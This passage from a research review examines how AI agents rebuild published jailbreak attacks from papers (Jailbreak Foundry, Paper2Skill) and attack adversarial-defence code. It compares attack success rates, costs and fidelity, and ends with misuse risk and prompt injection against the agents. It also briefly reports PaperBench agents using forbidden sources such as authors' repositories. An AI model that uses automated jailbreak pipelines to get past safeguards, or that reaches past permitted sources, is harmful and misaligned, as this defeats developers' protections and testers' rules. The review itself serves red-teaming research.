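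A suite also depends on the gradients that the defence's code supplies. The SABRE and DiffPure papers both used AutoAttack and still reported inflated scores, because the gradients it received were wrong or approximate. AutoAttack now warns about zero gradients and randomness, and RobustBench flags a model if Square, which does not use gradients, does better than the attacks that do. These checks catch some faults but can miss others, because a black-box attack such as Square can be too weak to reveal them.

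Three papers from 2026 still describe overestimated robustness as a problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* reports systematic weaknesses that standard evaluation misses, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* observes that defences for language models are now undergoing the same correction. These papers don't separate coding errors from badly chosen attacks, so the SABRE and diffusion cases are better evidence that faulty code still inflates robustness scores.

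AutoAttack does not cover patches against object detectors. *REAP* gives testers a standard set of signs and a standard way to render patches on them, but they still have to choose an attack and make sure their implementation works.

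## Rebuilding attacks from papers with AI agents

Shared suites such as AutoAttack cover only well-studied settings, so testers still have to rebuild new attacks that have no reference code. AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, writing and running code, and reacting to the results. Most of the direct evidence for this concerns jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. For a jailbreak, ASR is the share of these requests that the model answers, according to a human or automated judge.

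### A planner, a coder and an auditor

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, describe a system, first released in February 2026, that turns jailbreak papers into working programs. It splits the job between three agents, each running on a different company's model:

1. The planner reads the paper and any public code, and writes a detailed specification of the attack.
2. The coder turns the specification into a program that fits a shared library, and tests it until it runs.
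3. The auditor compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends a list of discrepancies back to the coder.

The coder and auditor repeat their steps until the auditor accepts the program or they reach a limit. No attack took more than five rounds. The system then runs the attack on the paper's target model and dataset, with the same judge where possible, and compares the ASR with the published one. If it is more than ten points lower, another agent looks for the cause and patches the program once. The system keeps the patch unless it lowers the ASR.

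The auditor gives the specification priority over the original code, so it may approve a program that copies the planner's mistake. The ASR is also more sensitive to the choice of model for the planner than for the other agents. When Fang and colleagues ran the planner on a different model, Kimi K2.5, the ASR of one attack fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planner, that attack's ASR was 94%. Changing the model behind the coder or the auditor moved the ASR by at most 8.4 points on the three attacks they tried.

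The system rebuilt 30 attacks, eight of them from the paper's text alone because they had no usable public code. Each attack took between 3 and 96 minutes, with an average of 28.2. This is far less than the weeks or months reported in accounts of rebuilding by hand, but the time excludes the final comparison with the paper's score. It also depends on the shared library, about 2,000 lines that already handled access to models, datasets and logging.

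### How close the scores came

On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 points above the published ASRs, but this average is a poor measure of accuracy because overshoots cancel undershoots. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and their average size, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks scored within five points of the published ASR, and six missed it by more than ten. Three of the printed gaps do not match the scores beside them, and correcting them raises the average size to 5.9 points.

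The patching step also pulls the average towards zero, because it corrects only attacks that score too low. No agent investigated the attack that scored 20 points too high. Six attacks triggered patching, and their mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the patches, the overall average would have been about −1.5 points.

Some of the gaps could be due to chance. All 15 scores in the tests of different agents are even whole percentages, and so are 17 of the 30 main scores. This suggests that many of the tests used only 50 requests. With 50 requests, an attack with a true success rate of 80% could easily score 70% or 90%.

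Fang and colleagues do not compare the attacks with and without public code as groups. The averages below come from the scores in their table.

| | Attacks | Mean published ASR (%) | Mean gap (points) | Mean size of gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | 22 | 81.8 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Text only | 8 | 90.0 | −4.5 | 5.2 |

Relative to their papers, the attacks with code scored 6.4 points higher than those rebuilt from text alone, but this is not a controlled comparison, because the two groups contain different attacks. The text-only group had higher published scores, which left less room to exceed them. Across all 30 attacks, those with a published ASR of at least 90% fell short of it by an average of 3.2 points, while those below 80% exceeded it by 5.7. Among the attacks at 90% or above, the mean gap was −2.0 points with code and −5.0 without, a difference of 3.0 points.

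Fang and colleagues also replaced the human judges used in three of the papers, all in the text-only group. The replacement, the model GPT-4o, may have been stricter or more lenient than the humans.

The eight attacks without code seemed to need more work. Five of them went through five rounds of coding and auditing, compared with six of the 22 that had code.

### The same attacks with and without code

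Fang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which the system rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the reference code as well. Mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, a gain of 19.8 points. This is slightly inconsistent with the gains printed for the individual attacks, which average 20.8 points. The text-only scores in the table are the scores with code minus the printed gains.

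| Attack | Published ASR (%) | Text only (%) | With code (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABJ | 82.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 | 5.2 |
| EquaCode | 87.1 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 5.3 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0 | 53.2 | 88.0 | 34.8 |
| GTA | 100.0 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 48.6 |

GTA shows how missing code can make a model look more robust than it is. The paper reports that the attack always succeeds against GPT-4o, and the version rebuilt with code also always succeeded. A tester using the version rebuilt from the text alone would have concluded that the model resists about half of the attempts.

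Fang and colleagues find that the gain from having the code depends mostly on how complicated the attack is. A paper can describe a simple attack almost completely, so the code added about five points for those attacks. The gain was far larger for attacks that rely on a lot of surrounding code, because their papers left many default settings unstated. The code mostly supplied small details like these and rarely revealed a new idea. The step size and pixel range missing from *DPatch* are details of this kind.

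The average gain of about 20 points from having the code is probably too high for attacks in general. GTA and SATA-MLM account for 80% of the total gain, and the median is only 10.1 points. Fang and colleagues picked the five attacks partly because they included the ones that had most exceeded their papers' results in the main test, where the system had used the code. Selecting attacks that scored well with code makes code look more valuable. The selection left out ISA, which fell 16 points short of its paper's result even with code. It is also unclear whether the patching step ran on the text-only versions, two of which scored low enough to trigger it.

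The measured gain could also be too small, because the models may have seen some of the original repositories in training, which would have helped the "text only" versions. This is unlikely to explain every small gain, since EquaCode is the newest of the five and gained only 5.3 points.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse copy

On four of the five attacks, all but GTA, the text-only version came closer to the published score than the version with code. On those four, the text-only versions missed the published scores by an average of 6.3 points and the versions with code by 12.6. Access to the code clearly made the attacks stronger, but these scores do not show that it made them more faithful.

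If a rebuilt attack scores higher than its paper reported, either the attack or the way it was measured differs from the original. The company behind the target model may have updated it, the new judge may be more lenient, or the program may do something the original did not. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point overshoot of SATA-MLM to better reliability, including stronger retries. Those retries give the attack more chances to succeed, so it is not quite the same attack as the original.

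A rebuilt attack that is stronger than the original can make a new model look less robust than an older one when it is more robust. Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 68% on last year's model, and a tester's rebuilt version scores 80% on this year's. If the rebuilt version would have scored 88% on last year's model, the new model is the more robust one. The rebuilt version can also be an unfairly strong baseline for a new attack. The extra strength does little harm if the tester only wants to know whether a model can fail, because each success is a real failure, provided the judge is right.

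Matching the published score doesn't prove that a rebuilt attack is a good copy. The published attack success rate for ReNeLLM is 58.9%. The full system's version scored 72.4%, and the version built without the planner scored 58.0%. Fang and colleagues count this difference as a loss of 14.4 points, even though the version built without the planner would be the better reproduction if judged only by the published score.

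For this reason, they also compared some programs directly. They checked four rebuilt attacks against the original code on eight criteria, and all four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. ReNeLLM scored 13, and they found no change to its central method, so the target model, the judge or a setting probably caused its overshoot. For another attack, they ran the original and rebuilt programs on the same three requests, and both succeeded on the same two.

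These checks are better evidence of fidelity than the average gap, but they cover only a few attacks. They also require the original code, so nobody could have done them for the eight attacks rebuilt from text. Running the original and rebuilt code on the same model, with the same judge and many more requests, would distinguish errors in the rebuilt code from the effects of changes in the test.

### Equal averages and large misses

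*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that runs attacks through a shared program instead of writing a new program for each one. The system extracts a structured description of the method from the paper, with references to the passages that support it, and converts the description into a "Skill", a package of instructions and templates that the shared program uses to test a model.

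Six attacks rebuilt from their papers had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 72.65%, compared with 72.86% in the papers. The gaps for individual attacks were much larger.

| Attack | Published ASR (%) | Rebuilt ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEA | 90.38 | 79.81 | −10.57 |
| FITD | 88.00 | 82.00 | −6.00 |
| ICE | 72.60 | 84.42 | +11.82 |
| GPP | 71.20 | 71.15 | −0.05 |
| LSR | 28.00 | 65.50 | +37.50 |
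| SSR | 87.00 | 53.00 | −34.00 |

Only GPP came close to its published score. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 16.7 points, almost three times that of *Jailbreak Foundry*. The mean signed gap was just −0.22 points, and the two largest gaps nearly cancel each other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the signed mean hides these differences and does not show that the rebuilt attacks are equivalent to the originals. They ran each attack only once.

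Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. About 10% of the tests ended with no clear verdict or no result, and Wu and colleagues counted these as failures. Across all tests, ASR was 76.0% under that rule, compared with 84.6% among the tests with a clear verdict. The scoring rule cannot explain why LSR more than doubled its published score.

One possible reason is that the details an agent needs are scattered through the paper, as another of their experiments suggests. For nine papers, they built packages from different parts of the text and tested them on GPT-4o. Packages built from the first 24,000 characters of each paper had an ASR of 33.3%, compared with 60.6% when the same amount of text came from the beginning, middle and end. A single method paragraph, which they chose knowing which facts mattered, gave 42.8%.

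But a background paragraph alone still gave 32.2%, almost as much as the opening 24,000 characters. Such a paragraph presumably contains little detail about how the attack works, so the model writing the test cases must supply much of the rest. A rebuilt attack may succeed because the model is good at writing attacks, even if it has not reproduced the paper's method. This might explain some overshoots, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

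### Tests of rebuilding papers in general

PaperBench measures how well agents can rebuild machine-learning papers. Starace and colleagues gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, without the authors' code, and graded their work against 8,316 requirements. Each requirement concerns the code, whether it runs, or whether it reproduces the paper's results. One paper is about training models to resist adversarial images, but most have nothing to do with attacks.

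In April 2025, the best agent met 21.0% of PaperBench's weighted requirements. On the three papers with a full human comparison, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for humans. In August 2026, Qwen, a Chinese AI developer, published a comparison with much higher scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. Qwen's previous model had scored 64.8%.

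These scores suggest that agents can now rebuild most of a typical machine-learning paper without its code. However, the agents had clarifications from the papers' authors. For *DPatch*, one sentence from the authors could have settled which of the two update rules they used.

The agents may also be recalling existing code, since the code for almost all 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that later models might have seen it in training. Agents can also look it up during the test. In ten of the original 646 runs, an agent used a forbidden source such as the authors' repository, and the team set its score to zero. Newly published attacks would give a cleaner test.

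PaperBench also shows that inspecting code is a weak substitute for running it. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, a model grades only the code, and nobody runs it. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s auditor also inspects code without running it, so the paper's comparison with published results matters.

Starace and colleagues note that even the original authors' code would often fall short of full marks on their benchmark, because it is incomplete or contains bugs.

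### Agents that attack defences

*AutoAdvExBench* tests a related skill on image classifiers. The agent gets the code of a published defence and has to write a white-box attack that breaks it. It usually starts from a standard attack such as PGD and does not have to rebuild a particular one from a paper. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its normal level.

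The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research repositories and 24 that Google had rewritten as clean, simple exercises. In the first version, from March 2025, the best result was 75% on the exercises and 21% on the research code. In the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, later that year, a combination of agents reached 87% and 37%. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so even 37% was more than one might have expected. A web search in early December 2026 found no newer scores. Given the progress on PaperBench, current agents would probably do considerably better.

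The difference between the exercises and the research code suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the state of the code. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations to accept an image and return class scores in a usable form. It obtained gradients from 22 and failed before that point on the other 29. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full attack on 11.

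Agents had particular trouble with old software. No agent in that version broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 does not have. The old *DPatch* repository could cause similar trouble.

In early experiments, agents did no better when given the defence's paper as well as its code, and sometimes did worse. *AutoAdvExBench* attributes this to agents getting stuck before the paper's description became useful. It also cites earlier work in which human attackers learned more from a defence's code than from its paper. These findings and the five rebuilt jailbreaks suggest that code is still useful when an agent does the programming.

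### What automated rebuilding costs

The studies measure cost in different ways. A token is a short piece of text, typically part of a word, and companies usually charge for model use by the token.

| System | Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak Foundry* | rebuild one attack | 28.2 minutes, 3.86 million tokens |
| *Paper2Skill* | build one package | about 33,000 tokens |
| *Paper2Skill* | write one test case | about 70,000 tokens |
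| PaperBench (o1, 2025) | rebuild one paper | about $400 |
| PaperBench (o3-mini, 2025) | grade one attempt | about $66 |
| *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) | attack one defence | $0.51 to $3.74 |

*Jailbreak Foundry*'s token count comes from a sample of 12 attacks. About 84% of the tokens were cached, meaning the model had already processed the same text, so the total overstates the real expense. The coder, which writes, tests and repairs the program, used two thirds of the tokens.

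Wu and colleagues point out that *Jailbreak Foundry* uses about 116 times as many tokens to build an attack as *Paper2Skill* uses to build a package, but they caution that the two systems produce different things. *Paper2Skill* also uses tokens to write test cases, and after about 55 cases it has used as many on writing them as *Jailbreak Foundry* uses to build an attack. The larger tests in their comparison had 520 cases. The attacks built by *Jailbreak Foundry* also use tokens when they run, so these figures do not show which system uses fewer tokens overall.

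With any of these systems, writing the program now costs little compared with weeks of a researcher's time. Reducing the cost of checking it is harder. PaperBench's model judge replaces the slow expert grading for $66 an attempt, but it needs a detailed list of requirements, which nobody has for a newly published attack. The judge also sometimes disagrees with human graders, with an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean complete agreement. When the code is missing, an agent therefore saves the tester most of the programming time, but the tester still has no quick way to check whether the result is the published attack.

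### From text prompts to image attacks

Fang and colleagues tested only text attacks that do not need the target model's gradients. They write that white-box attacks would require new interfaces to the model's internal values, and that image attacks would need different judges. So their results do not directly apply to attacks like DPatch, which depend on details such as pixel ranges, box formats and loss functions.

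*AutoAdvExBench* covers white-box image attacks but not the reconstruction of a specific attack from its paper. None of these four studies measures how faithfully an agent can rebuild a patch attack on an object detector. Judging by PaperBench, current agents can probably handle the mechanical parts easily. Computing mAP also doesn't require a model to act as judge, which avoids one source of error in the jailbreak studies.

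Using agents would not resolve the ambiguity in *DPatch*, which gives two contradictory update rules. The planner would have to choose one, and the auditor would approve a program that followed the plan. An agent could probably build both versions in minutes, but only if the planner noticed and reported the contradiction. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s auditor has instructions to record such ambiguities and consult the authors' code about them, if it is available.

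### The risk of misuse

Fang and colleagues warn that their jailbreak system could help attackers, because less engineering work "may lower the barrier for misuse by making attacks easier to reproduce". They call for responsible release and have made their code public. Wu and colleagues give a similar warning about their own jailbreak system and recommend deciding what to publish, and who may have access, based on each package's risk.

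Automated rebuilding weakens the case for withholding code from attackers who cannot program, but does not remove it. GTA's success rate was about half as high without the original code, so withholding the code of a complicated attack could still slow some attackers down.

The agents are also open to attack, because the papers and repositories they read are written by strangers and could contain hidden instructions meant to influence the planner, coder or auditor. Fang and colleagues note this risk and recommend that future versions treat every paper and repository as untrusted and inspect repositories in an isolated environment.
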